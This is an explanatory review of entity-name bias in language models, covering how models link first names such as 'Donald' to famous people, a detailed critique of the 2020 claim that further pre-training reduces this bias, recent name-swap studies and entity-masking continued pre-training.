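# Can continued pre-training on different corpora remove entity-name bias from language models?

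## How a first name comes to stand for a famous person

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, and they come to associate a celebrity's first name with some of what people write about that celebrity. For example, the sentence "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald" is about a private person and has nothing to do with politics. But when Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, gave it to the largest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, the most likely next word was "Trump", with a probability of about one in three.

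Researchers use the term "grounding" for a model's treatment of a first name as a reference to one particular known person. Grounding contributes to entity-name bias, a broader tendency for models to apply facts, sentiment or expectations about a famous person to text about someone else with the same name. The researchers worried that a CV-screening system might reject an applicant called Donald because of the ill feeling around the name in its training text. They also hoped that further training on different text might weaken the link. Whether it does is harder to establish than it seems, partly because "further training" covers several procedures, and partly because a link can disappear from a model's output but remain inside the model.

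### Why one Donald crowds out the others

GPT-2 and its successors learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more likely. Over billions of repetitions, the predictions come to reflect the patterns in the corpus. If most mentions of "Donald" in the corpus refer to Donald Trump, a high probability for "Trump" after "Donald" is a good prediction in general, but it can cause errors when the text is about another Donald.

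A first name seems to come to stand for a famous person when that person accounts for a large share of its written uses, though a handful of names is thin evidence for a rule. Donald ranked fifteenth among men's names in the 1990 US census, so the country has a great many Donalds, including many who are never written about. Trump alone had 2,844,894 mentions in the tally that Shwartz and colleagues used of the people US news media discussed most in 2018. Being mentioned often is not enough, however. Robert Mueller, then the special counsel investigating Russian interference, had 322,466 mentions, not far below Hillary Clinton's 373,952, yet GPT-2 went from the bare word "Hillary" to "Clinton" and not from "Robert" to "Mueller". Robert was the third most common man's name, while Hillary ranked only 788th among women's.

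Newer and much larger counts support this. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) used OLMo, a family of models whose makers publish all of the training text. It counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products occur in the 7.4 trillion tokens of that text, then repeatedly asked two OLMo models which of two entities was more popular. For people, the models' rankings correlated with the counts at 0.82 in the smaller model and 0.84 in the larger, where 1 would mean an identical order. Wikipedia page views also correlated with the counts at 0.82, so the data on people can't cleanly separate exposure in the corpus from fame in the world. The study makes uneven coverage a very plausible cause of grounding, but it did not test first names. It excluded ambiguous aliases, so a bare "Donald" would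 not have counted for anyone.

Nearly all the direct experiments on first names and famous bearers use models from 2019 to 2022, which are now outdated. The recent evidence is less direct. In *Select, Don't Train* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini had to match names in news text to entries on a list of candidates. In several cases it matched "England" to the country when the correct answer, the football team, was also on the list. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 22 models, which tended to pick a well-known wrong answer over a correct but obscure one.

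The results are different for ordinary names. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that replaced made-up names in factual questions with common real ones. Scores rose in some languages and fell in others. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) checked for the influence of celebrity names and found that most models' choices among Chinese names had no significant relationship with the names' popularity online. These results don't rule out grounding in newer models, but they suggest that the problem lies with particular names that have a dominant bearer.

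### Fame is a different signal from gender or race

Names also hint at a person's gender, age, ethnicity and nationality, and models respond to those hints. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, describe names as both personal identifiers and social signals. They recall a 2004 field experiment in which job applicants with white-sounding names got roughly 50% more callbacks than comparable applicants with Black-sounding ones. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for such effects in five small open models, which had to fill blanks such as "_ is going to be the next director, managing 10 teams" with one of two first names. Over 300,000 answers, the models on the whole leaned towards names that were more female, older, more popular and whiter. ("Popular" here means common among babies, not famous.)

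That bias is about groups, so it should affect "Kenneth" about as much as "Donald", since both names suggest an American man of a certain age. Entity-name bias should affect "Donald" but not "Kenneth". To isolate it, a researcher has to compare names that match on everything except the famous bearer. Shwartz and colleagues partly did this by comparing only names of the same gender when they tested how recognisable the texts generated for each name were. One grounded name would barely change an average over hundreds of names, like those Bhetwal and colleagues report.

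Careless name swaps mix the two effects. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) show GPT-4 solving a logic puzzle when the worked example in the prompt is the "Linda problem", a staple of psychology textbooks, but failing once they rename Linda "Bob". That swap changes gender as well as fame, so fame may not explain the failure. Another of their tests replaces Taylor Swift with Lauren in a question about a concert tour. This keeps gender fixed, but the question is about the celebrity herself, so the test shows whether fame distracts a model, not whether the model carries that fame over to a stranger with the same name. Even well-matched names may differ in how a model splits them into tokens, as Emily and Emilee do.

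### Three ways to train a model further

Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns from raw text that nobody has labelled. Three procedures can follow it.

Continued pre-training carries on with new raw text and the same kind of objective. For a next-word model, the quantity that training drives down is

loss = −Σ log p(word | all the words before it),

summed over every word of the new corpus. Models of another type, such as BERT and RoBERTa, learn by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides, and for them continued pre-training means more hidden words. The classic case is Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. They took RoBERTa, which had already learned from 160 gigabytes of English, and trained copies of it for another 12,500 steps on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews, with 2 to 8 billion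 tokens in each corpus.

Intermediate-task training means training a model on labelled examples of a helper task before training it on the target task, the one its developers care about. In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa on one of eleven helper tasks, each with between 9,741 and 392,702 training examples, and then on a target task. They suspected that the intermediate training made the model lose some of what it had learned in pre-training. Fine-tuning is the last step, and it trains the model either on the target task or on examples of how to follow instructions.

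| Procedure | Data | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | Raw text | The next word, or a hidden one |
| Intermediate-task training | Labelled examples of a helper task | The helper task's answers |
| Fine-tuning | Labelled examples of the final task, or instructions with good responses | The final task's answers, or the response |

The same text can be used for continued pre-training or fine-tuning. Training a model to guess hidden words in film reviews is continued pre-training, while training it to label those reviews "positive" or "negative" is fine-tuning. Gururangan and colleagues also continued pre-training on the texts of their task datasets, without the labels.

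Training a next-word model on raw text corrects its prediction after every "Donald" in the corpus, and that prediction shows whether the model links the name to a famous person. Training on a labelled task usually corrects only the answer. It may teach the model to ignore who Donald is when a question is about the given passage, while the prediction after "Donald" changes only as a side effect or hardly at all.

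### From counts to training

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 uses of "Donald", and "Trump" comes next in 700 of them, or 70%. Adding 9,000 uses in which Donald is a neighbour, a plumber or a character in a novel, and "Trump" never follows, would lower the rate to 700 in 10,000, or 7%. Lowering it to 1% would take 69,000 of these generic uses instead of 9,000.

A model trained on the whole pool in random order, and given only the first name, should assign "Trump" a probability near 7%. If p is that probability, the model's loss is −700 log p − 9,300 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.07.

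Continued pre-training works differently because the model no longer sees the old text when it trains on the new text. The second phase covers only the 9,000 generic uses, and the loss on those is smallest at 0%. A long second phase could therefore push the model well below the pooled rate, while a short one would stop partway down from 70%, depending on the number of steps and the size of each correction. When this effect is destructive, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as the tendency of a model that learns tasks in sequence to overwrite its representations of earlier ones. A common precaution, according to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026), is to mix some of the old data back in. In the invented example, that would raise the target above 0%.

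Some training examples change a model more than others. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, inserted single odd texts into a model's training, which was continued pre-training in some runs and instruction fine-tuning in others. Each text took one place in a batch of eight, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. After training on a text that called vermilion the colour of joy, the model also gave vermilion as a colour for polluted water and human skin, replacing answers it had previously given with high certainty. Such effects occurred mainly when the model had given a text's key word a probability below about one in a thousand beforehand. In a strongly grounded model, many ordinary surnames after "Donald" are also that improbable, so repeating a few examples might change the model's predictions a lot, perhaps by making a new surname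 the most likely one. This is a guess, because Sun and colleagues tested colours, places, jobs and foods, not names.

The model also uses the text around the name. Suppose the original 1,000 uses come from news and the added 9,000 from novels. A model that can tell the two apart does best by predicting "Trump" 70% of the time in news and 0% in novels. The 7% average then applies to neither, and the old link is unchanged in news. Models can learn to make this kind of distinction. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) placed each document's web address in front of it during training, and found that putting wikipedia.org in front of a prompt later cut toxic output several-fold.

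Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* that a learned link can depend on its surroundings. They taught a small model made-up capitals in the form "The capital of X is Y". It completed that sentence almost perfectly, but after "- Capital of X:" it gave the right answer 0.0% of the time. A second model, previously trained on other facts in five different wordings, gave the right answer 97.7% of the time after the same training on the new facts. This complicates the explanation based on news and novels, because success depended mostly on the last few words before the answer, and adding 30 tokens of unrelated text at the start made no difference. If names behave the same way, the link may depend more on the words beside the name ("President", "my friend") than on the genre.

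### What it would mean to remove the link

The weakest claim that the bias has been removed is that, in neutral contexts such as the best-friend sentence, the model no longer favours the famous surname or starts generating text about the famous man. A researcher can check this with a list of prompts, but the results only cover those prompts.

Another test is whether swapping the names of two people in a passage changes a model's answer to a question about it. The answer should change only as the swap requires, and any other change is a name-swap flip. A model with no such flips could still complete "Donald" with "Trump", because the task doesn't require a surname. A model that has stopped producing the surname could also still give answers that show suspicion of people named Donald.

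The hardest claim to establish is that no link between the first name and the famous person can be recovered from the model, even with unusual prompts, brief retraining or direct measurement of its internal states. A model's failure to show the link in ordinary tests is weak evidence for this. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether models could reproduce facts from Wikipedia in their original context and then answer questions about them in other wordings. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. With such reasoning, they recalled a good part of the missing facts. Similarly, a model that no longer connects "Donald" with Trump in a dozen test prompts might still store the link. Links between frequent pairs may be especially hard to erase. *On Linear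 Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that the more often the two halves of a relation occur together in pre-training, the more likely the model is to form a link between them that can be read with a simple linear formula.

Erasing the link between a first name and a famous person in every context would be a mistake. After "A new report from CNN says that Donald", it is sensible to assume the famous Donald, and a model that didn't would understand the news less well. *Knowledge Graphs for Enhancing Large Language Models in Entity Disambiguation* (2025) discusses a sentence that lists Justin, Stefani and Kate among the most popular people on MTV and Twitter. A reader should think of celebrities there, even if it is unclear whether Justin is Justin Timberlake or Justin Bieber.

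So the forecast should stay high after the CNN prompt and fall after the best-friend prompt to roughly the share of all Donalds whose surname is Trump. But a model that has only learned to treat names as generic in novels and famous in news would also pass both tests. A CV is neither a novel nor a news report, so an employer couldn't tell from those two results whether the model treats a name on a CV as generic or famous.

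## The 2020 study of names and the claim that more pre-training helps

The idea that further pre-training could weaken the link between a name and its famous bearer comes from the end of the abstract of a 2020 paper by Shwartz and colleagues. They describe as a "silver lining" that their experiments suggest "additional pre-training on different corpora may mitigate this bias". The experiments compared models that various teams had pre-trained on different corpora, and also trained one model on labelled exam questions before its final task. None of them continued pre-training a model on raw text. The comparison makes it likely that the corpus matters. Training on the exam questions made answers flip less often on average when names were swapped, but in one of the two tasks, flips became slightly more common on the questions where names mattered most.

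### From a first name to a surname

Shwartz and colleagues took famous people from two lists, the 100 people US news media discussed most in 2018 and the 100 people the television channel A&E picked as the most influential of the millennium. They kept only those whose names consist of a first name followed by a surname. They then prompted eight text-generating models with each first name in four ways: alone, after "A new report from CNN says that", after "A newly published biography of", and at the end of a sentence introducing a best friend. They counted a name as grounded if a model's most likely continuation was the famous person's surname, with or without a middle initial.

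The table gives the most likely next word in GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, for six names that ordinary Americans also have.

| First name | Name alone | News prompt | Biography prompt | Best-friend prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald | Trump, 70.8% | Trump, 99.0% | Trump, 93.2% | Trump, 34.1% |
| Hillary | Clinton, 80.9% | Clinton, 91.6% | Clinton, 82.9% | Clinton, 46.5% |
| Bernie | Sanders, 66.8% | Sanders, 95.9% | Sanders, 84.8% | Sanders, 24.9% |
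| Marco | Rubio, 15.2% | Rubio, 98.1% | Polo, 68.4% | no surname |
| Benjamin | Netanyahu, 10.8% | Netanyahu, 78.9% | Franklin, 61.3% | no surname |
| Elizabeth | no surname | Warren, 90.1% | Taylor, 17.1% | no surname |

For Donald, Hillary and Bernie, the famous surname comes first in every column, though its probability drops steeply in the best-friend prompt. GPT2-XL follows Marco with Rubio (then a US senator) after a mention of CNN, with Polo after a mention of a biography, and with no surname after "my best friend". Marco is therefore no reason to retrain the model, which already uses the context much as a reader would. Only the few names that stay linked to a famous person in a sentence about private life need a remedy.

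The measure is rough because it counts the most likely word even when that word's probability is low. Benjamin, for example, counts as grounded in Netanyahu at 10.8%. After the bare name "Richard", GPT2-XL produced "B. Spencer", the name of a white supremacist, and the researchers called for a closer look at the model's training data. But the probability of that "B" was only 2.1%, so the model did not strongly favor any continuation. The measure can also miss grounding. The researchers point out that text about Hillary Clinton may call her "Hillary Rodham Clinton" or just "Hillary", and neither would count. A prediction of Marco Polo also doesn't count when the person on the list is Marco Rubio.

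### Models with different training text

The eight models had learned from different kinds of text, which is the nearest the surname test comes to the question of corpora. These are the shares of famous people whose surname a model produced, averaged over the four prompts:

| Model | Main training text | People in the news | Historical figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Fiction | 5.3% | 17.2% |
| GPT2-small | Web pages | 38.0% | 27.7% |
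| GPT2-XL | Web pages | 44.7% | 33.6% |
| XLNet-large | Web pages | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| TransformerXL | Wikipedia | 15.2% | 42.2% |

The pattern is what one would expect if models learn to associate names with the famous people in their corpus. GPT, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-2, was trained on novels and rarely produced the surname of anyone in the news. The percentages fit a list of 71 people, so GPT's average of 5.3% is about four people per prompt. TransformerXL, which was trained on Wikipedia, favoured historical figures and gave the famous surname for 37.5% of them even in the best-friend prompt. Shwartz and colleagues conclude that differences in the genre of the training data are likely to explain at least part of the variation.

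The 2020 study couldn't isolate the effect of the corpus because the models also differ in size and design. Size has its own effect. The four GPT-2 models were trained on the same text, yet the share of news figures whose surname the model produced after the first name alone rose from 22.5% in the smallest to 50.7% in the largest. Design, or something else about the training, seems to matter too. XLNet was also trained mainly on web text, but even its large version had a share well below that of the smallest GPT-2.

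GPT and GPT2-small are the most closely matched pair. They have similar designs and roughly 120 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) each, so the gap between 5.3% and 38.0% is the best evidence in the paper for an effect of the corpus. But the two corpora differ in more than genre. GPT-2's was several times larger and more recent. GPT's novels come from a collection of about 2015, so they could hardly have contained the coverage of Trump's presidency. More recent text might have produced a more grounded model, whatever its genre.

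The lists also include LeBron James, Oprah Winfrey, Galileo Galilei and Napoleon Bonaparte, whose first names seldom belong to anyone else in English text. A model that continues "LeBron" with "James" therefore shows little bias against other people named LeBron. The averages combine these names with common ones such as Donald and Robert, so they measure how many famous people's names a model can complete, and only partly how often it would mistake a stranger for one of those people.

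GPT's results also show how easily a test can miss a link between a first name and a surname. GPT produced none of the historical surnames when given only the first name, but 39.1% of them when given the biography prompt. If a researcher retrained another model until it matched GPT on bare names, adding a single word such as "biography" to the prompt might still lead it to produce many of the surnames.

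Even a perfect comparison of corpora would not answer the main question, because each of these models was trained from scratch. GPT's low score shows that a model can avoid learning a link to Trump from text that seldom mentions him, but not what happens when a model that has already learned the link is trained on novels.

### What the models wrote about each name

A model can link a first name to a particular person without producing that person's surname, so Shwartz and colleagues also looked at what the models wrote when the prompt didn't call for a surname. They took the most common male and female names in the US, added first names from the news list, and had each model complete "[NAME] is a" 50 times per name, with 150 tokens each time. Then they removed the name and, for every pair of names of the same gender, trained a simple classifier to tell from the remaining words which name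 had started the text. This is easy if, for example, texts about Donald often mention elections and texts about Kenneth do not.

They scored the classifier with F1, which combines the share of its guesses for a name that were right with the share of that name's texts it found. A perfect score is 1, and guessing between two names gives about 0.5. In GPT2-XL the average name scored 0.549, barely better than guessing, but Bernie scored 0.966, Donald 0.922, Hillary 0.869 and Barack 0.832. Virginia (0.767) and Irma (0.739) also scored well above average, probably because Virginia is a state and Irma was a hurricane in 2017. A name can therefore be recognisable without a famous human bearer, as long as one use of it dominates the rest.

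The researchers repeated the test with shorter and longer texts and with another way of sampling words, and they call the results highly consistent. That description fits the politicians in GPT2-XL, where Bernie never scored below 0.830, but it fits other models less well. In GPT, Barack was missing from the ten most recognisable names in the main run but came first in the other three, with scores from 0.816 to 0.981. In XLNet-large, Hillary was the only name to appear in the top ten at both 75 and 150 tokens. Only the GPT-2 family's rankings consistently show which names are grounded.

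The sentiment test used the same texts. A classifier trained on film reviews scored each one for negative sentiment, and the researchers averaged the scores for each name. In GPT2-XL the mean over all names was 0.331, with a standard deviation of 0.077, and Donald's score was 0.546. In GPT2-small, Bernie, Donald and Hillary were among the four most negative names. One of the most negative texts called Hillary "a most reckless candidate", and another called Donald a "dangerous ideologue" and went on to discuss Republican plans for the Supreme Court. GPT-2 was imitating political coverage, which is often hostile, so the negative sentiment results from the grounding and is not separate evidence for it.

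Negative sentiment can also have causes other than grounding. The name with the highest negative score in GPT2-XL was Alice, at 0.620, and no politician of that name explains the score. GPT's texts had an average negative score of 0.687, about twice GPT2-XL's, although GPT was the least grounded model for people in the news. With longer texts, GPT2-small's ten most negative names included Tyrone and Jermaine, which Americans tend to associate with Black men. A fall in a name's negative score after retraining would therefore be weak evidence of reduced grounding, unless the texts had also stopped being about the politician.

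### One question, two orders of names

People worry about the decisions models make when screening CVs, so Shwartz and colleagues also tested whether names change a model's answers. They wrote 26 templates, each with slots for two names and a question whose answer depends on what the text says about the two people. In one, the first person is good with technology, the second is a self-declared Luddite, and the model must decide which is more likely to use a personal email server.

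With Hillary in the first position and Susan in the second, Hillary is good with technology and Susan is the Luddite. The text supports the answer "Hillary", and so does the association with Hillary Clinton's private email server, a major story in the 2016 election. When the names are swapped, the text supports "Susan", but the association still favors "Hillary". A model that answers "Hillary" both times makes a name-swap flip, because it chooses the technical person in one version and the Luddite in the other. A model that chooses the technical person both times gets both versions right, and one that chooses the Luddite both times gets both wrong, but neither flips.

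The flip rate measures how much a model's answers depend on names, but it has to be read alongside accuracy. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, XLNet-base flipped only 7.3% of the time. But it answered just 54.5% of the template questions correctly, and a model that always chose the first person mentioned might do about as well without ever flipping. Such preferences can be strong. In the fill-in-the-blank test by Bhetwal and colleagues, the odds that a model would choose the first of the two names on offer were between 2.5 to 1 and 22 to 1. XLNet-large was much more accurate than XLNet-base, at 82.9%, but flipped about twice as often, at 14.8%.

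The claim about further training is based on RoBERTa-large, which flipped 9.8% of the time after fine-tuning on SQuAD. The rate was 34.6% for pairs that included Hillary, which fits the explanation based on fame. In XLNet-large, however, the five names with the most flips were Emily, Irma, Thomas, Jennifer and Christine. None of these is as closely associated with one famous person as Donald is with Trump or Hillary with Clinton, so something other than fame must cause some of the flips.

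The 9.8% rate applies only to these 26 templates and these names, so it can't be used to estimate how often names distort answers in ordinary use. At least one template repeats a news story about a person on the list, which makes the error it measures more likely. That is reasonable in a test of whether the problem exists.

### What training on RACE changed

Shwartz and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on RACE, a large set of reading passages with multiple-choice questions from English exams. They then fine-tuned it on either SQuAD or Winogrande, whose sentences mention two people or things and leave a blank for one of them, and compared the results with those of RoBERTa-large fine-tuned the same way without RACE. This is intermediate-task training, which they call "pre-fine-tuning" in the body of the paper. The abstract's term, "pre-training", is a loose description at best.

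| Measure | SQuAD only | RACE, then SQuAD | Winogrande only | RACE, then Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, all templates | 9.8% | 7.7% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Flips, five most affected templates | 31.2% | 33.8% | 12.7% | 0.8% |
| Flips in pairs with Hillary | 34.6% | 17.1% | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| Score on the template questions | 82.2 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| Score on the main task | 94.4 | 94.4 | 79.3 | 81.5 |

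On SQuAD, the average flip rate fell by about a fifth and the rate for Hillary halved, but the average for the five most affected templates rose from 31.2% to 33.8%. If the overall average gives all 26 templates equal weight, we can calculate the average for the other 21. Without RACE, the flip rates add up to 26 × 9.8 = 254.8 percentage points, of which the five worst templates account for 5 × 31.2 = 156. That leaves an average of 4.7% for the others. The same calculation with RACE gives 1.5%. So the training removed about two thirds of the flips where they were already rare and none where they were common, though the five worst templates may not be the same in both models. The rise in the worst five may well be noise, but there is no sign of the fall that a real remedy should produce.

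The SQuAD result can also be read as mainly an improvement in comprehension, with a smaller reduction in the model's dependence on names. RACE cut the model's errors on the template questions from 17.8% to 12.1%. If the model always answers with one of the two names, every flip consists of one right answer and one wrong one, so half the flip rate is the share of answers that are wrong because of a flip. That share fell from 4.9% to 3.9%. The other errors, which the model makes whichever way round the names are, fell from 12.9% to 8.3%, a larger drop in both percentage points and proportion.

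The Winogrande results support the claim better. With RACE, flips fell from 2.5% to 0.2%, while the error rate on the template questions fell from 9.5% to 3.9%, so name-dependent errors shrank proportionally much more than the rest. But flips were already rare without RACE. By the same arithmetic, five templates produced nearly all the flips that RoBERTa-large made without it, so the improvement reflects how the model handled a few sentences. Even with RACE, pairs with Hillary flipped 2.4% of the time and pairs with Barack 2.2%, more than ten times the average.

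Shwartz and colleagues guess that the Winogrande models were nearly immune from the start because the Winogrande training set contains many names used generically, for nobody in particular, and these examples helped remove the associations. This idea matters for anyone who hopes to fix grounding with new text, because it suggests what a corrective corpus would need to contain. The contrast with SQuAD fits this guess, since SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, where a name usually does belong to somebody notable.

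This result fits other explanations equally well. Winogrande's sentences have almost the same form as the templates, with two people, a contrast between them and a blank to fill. Fine-tuning on thousands of such sentences should teach a model to follow the contrast, whatever the names. A model fine-tuned on SQuAD has to pick a phrase out of a passage, and gets much less practice choosing between two people. Separating these explanations would require fine-tuning a model on Winogrande sentences with celebrities' names in them. If flips stayed rare, the format would explain the result, and if they became common, the generic names would.

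Training on RACE similarly combines exposure to new passages with practice at answering questions about them, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Continued pre-training on the RACE passages alone would have directly tested the claim as worded in the abstract. The researchers also didn't train a comparison model for equally long on another labelled dataset, so the gain may not be specific to RACE.

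There is also little evidence. The researchers tested one model, with and without RACE, on 26 templates, and they report no error bars or repeated training runs. Fine-tuning the same model twice with different random seeds can produce noticeably different behaviour on unusual questions, so it is unclear whether a change from 9.8% to 7.7% would happen again.

The most serious gap is that the paper did not measure how strongly RoBERTa-large linked "Donald" with "Trump", either before or after RACE, although it set out to measure such links. Its surname test covered only models that generate text, and RoBERTa predicts hidden words instead. Hiding the word after "Donald" and recording the model's prediction at both stages would give both figures. Without them, the flips are equally compatible with the model having lost some of the link and with it having kept all of the link but learned to rely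 more on the passage.

### Names in the models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either the surname predictions or the training on RACE with current models. The surname test would be easy to run on open-weight models, because anyone can inspect their next-word probabilities. The recent work addresses related questions, and nearly all of it uses full names or random ones.

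*When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) is the closest study. Wang and Song chose 995 of the people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia biographies between October 2025 and October 2026, and wrote short texts about ordinary individuals with those names. For comparison, they swapped each name for one that shared only the first name, one that shared only the surname, one that differed by about one letter, and one unrelated to the celebrity's. They then asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna for the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender, and told them to use only what the text stated or clearly implied.

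Sharing a first name with a celebrity had no effect on the labels for occupation, age or country. When the texts didn't give these details, none of the three models supplied the celebrity's details for a person who shared only the first name. The models were also no more likely to claim that they knew such a person. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, claimed to recognise 18.5% of the names with a celebrity's first name and 19.9% of the unrelated ones. This is a much better result than GPT-2's record would suggest, but the test was also much easier, because a different surname after "Donald" is a strong hint that the text isn't about Trump. The best-friend sentence contains no such hint. Wang and Song did not test first names on their own.

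Their test is closer to the CV case, however, because applicants give their surnames. In another experiment, the models rated applicants for a senior leadership role from 1 to 10, based on a short note about hobbies. Sharing a first name with a public figure made no reliable difference to the average rating. That average combines film actors, athletes, musicians and politicians, so it could hide a penalty for the first names of a few unpopular politicians. Shwartz and colleagues had feared such a penalty for the name Donald.

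The celebrity's full name raised the average leadership rating by 0.28 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash and by 0.22 in GPT-5.6 Luna, although the second rise was not significant on the names that the researchers had held back for confirmation. Only GPT-5.6 Luna changed its labels for occupation, age and country in response to the name. For example, when a text mentioned only Sheryl Crow's long walks and vegetable patch, the model labelled the person's occupation as entertainment. Across all the texts without relevant information, it gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than for unrelated names, the age bracket 14.9 points more often and the country 6.8 points more often. The other two models never did. When a text stated facts that contradicted the celebrity's, such as that the person was a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, no model gave the celebrity's details instead.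 Wang and Song conclude that the danger now lies in what a text leaves out. The same concern applies to the best-friend prompt, which gives a model only a name.

They found that the effect on occupation labels was 30.7 points for people who drew attention throughout the year and 7.3 points for those whose page views spiked in a single month. The total number of page views made no reliable difference. Steady attention probably leaves more text, spread over more years of a corpus, although the study measured page views and not the training data. They also reduced the effect to zero without any training, by adding a sentence to the prompt warning that the person might share a name with a public figure and was not that figure. However, on texts that did reveal gender, the added sentence lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7%.

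Current models can still link a first name to celebrities, even though they don't apply a celebrity's details to someone who shares only that name. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a system that depends on these links. It prompts a language model to recall up to four famous people with the same name as a person, or a very similar one, and uses their nationalities to predict where that person comes from. The model may recall a famous person because only the first name matches.

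The hostile sentiment around Trump's name has also lasted. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, put the names of 984 politicians into the same sentences and had 16 open models judge, for example, the sentiment towards the politician or signs of misconduct. For each sentence they computed

score = (rating for this politician − average rating for all politicians) / standard deviation,

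and then averaged over sentences and tasks. Donald Trump had the lowest score of all, at −0.87, followed by Silvio Berlusconi at −0.63, while Joe Biden had +0.37. These are judgements about the politicians themselves, so they show that the associations exist and not that they spread to other Donalds. Two of the wider findings are relevant to retraining, though. Larger models showed more bias of this kind, much as larger GPT-2 models more often completed a bare first name with a famous surname. Instruction tuning, which is a form of fine-tuning, reduced it.

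Name swaps still change models' answers, even when the names aren't famous. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) replaced the names in 341 school maths problems with random others. Mistral-7B, a small open model, solved the original problem but failed the renamed one in 27.3% of the pairs, compared with 23.5% for Llama-3-8B and 18.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars" caused even more failures, so much of this effect is general sensitivity to small changes in the text. Some of RoBERTa's earlier 9.8% flip rate therefore probably had nothing to do with fame, and a fall to 7.7% could come from more stable answers in general.

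*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) reports a result similar to the one for RACE. Its test has 508 multiple-choice questions about scenes in which characters may be hiding hostility behind polite words. When the researchers renamed the characters consistently and left the dialogue and plot unchanged, four models lost between 3.54 and 9.74 percentage points of accuracy on average. Qwen3.8-Max, one of the larger models, lost the most. A model that the researchers had trained for the task kept its overall accuracy under both sets of new names. Training on a comprehension task was again associated with less dependence on names, and the test again measured only the answers, not the associations behind them.

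## Continued pre-training that masks entity names

Yan, Xiao and colleagues continued pre-training a model on raw text, which none of the name-swap experiments described so far did. In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2022), they hid whole names during this extra training, then tested the model on questions about people, places and organisations whose names they had changed. The training made the model better at handling unfamiliar names, but it seems to have done very little to reduce the model's use of what it had learned about familiar ones. A remedy for the Donald problem would have to reduce that use.

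### Renaming the answer

The model has to mark the words in a passage that answer a question, as in SQuAD. Yan and colleagues rename the answer in four steps.

1. Software looks for the name of a person, place or organisation in the correct answer. Questions without one drop out of the test.
2. It picks the words that can change. In a person's name, these are the first name and the surname. In an organisation's name, they are place names, words that nearly always serve as proper nouns, and words so rare that somebody probably invented them.
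3. It draws a replacement of the same kind.
4. It puts the new name in place of the old one throughout the passage and in the answer.

Since the rest of the passage stays the same, a model that answers from the passage should find the new name as easily as the old one.

Suppose the answer is the thriller writer Jack Higgins. The new name can be the answer to another question in the same test, so the passage might describe a novelist called Barack Obama. It can come from public lists, such as US government statistics on first names and surnames, which might produce Kevin Murphy. It can also be a random string with the same length and capitalisation, such as Wqtl Ozrkfbe.

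Comparing these sources of names separates two reasons why a new name might lower the score. A model may have learned that Jack Higgins is a British author and choose him for any question about a British author, without relying much on the passage. Yan and colleagues call this entity knowledge. Replacing his name with another from the same test removes the help from that knowledge but keeps a familiar kind of name, so the drop in score roughly measures how much the knowledge helped. If the score drops further with a name from a public list or a random string, the extra loss comes from unfamiliarity.

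The clearest figures are in the paper's first version, from 2021, in which only people were renamed. They give exact match scores on TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions. Exact match is the percentage of questions for which the model marked precisely the right words. SpanBERT is a variant of BERT that was pre-trained with runs of neighbouring words hidden instead of scattered tokens.

| Source of the names | BERT | RoBERTa | SpanBERT |
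|---|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 73.5 | 78.7 | 79.6 |
| Other answers in the same test | 63.6 | 72.0 | 72.4 |
| US name lists | 55.0 | 66.7 | 70.2 |
| Random strings | 28.1 | 40.1 | 57.0 |

Entity knowledge therefore accounted for about 7 points of SpanBERT's score, and random strings lowered it by another 15. On SQuAD, the same model lost only 3 points in total, even with random strings. Yan and colleagues think the difference comes from how the datasets were built. Human annotators marked the answers in SQuAD's passages, while TriviaQA's builders automatically matched questions with web text that contained the answer, whether or not the text gave any reason to choose it. Some of these questions can only be answered from prior knowledge, so part of the drop on TriviaQA comes from questions that renaming made impossible to answer, and models shouldn't be penalized for missing those.

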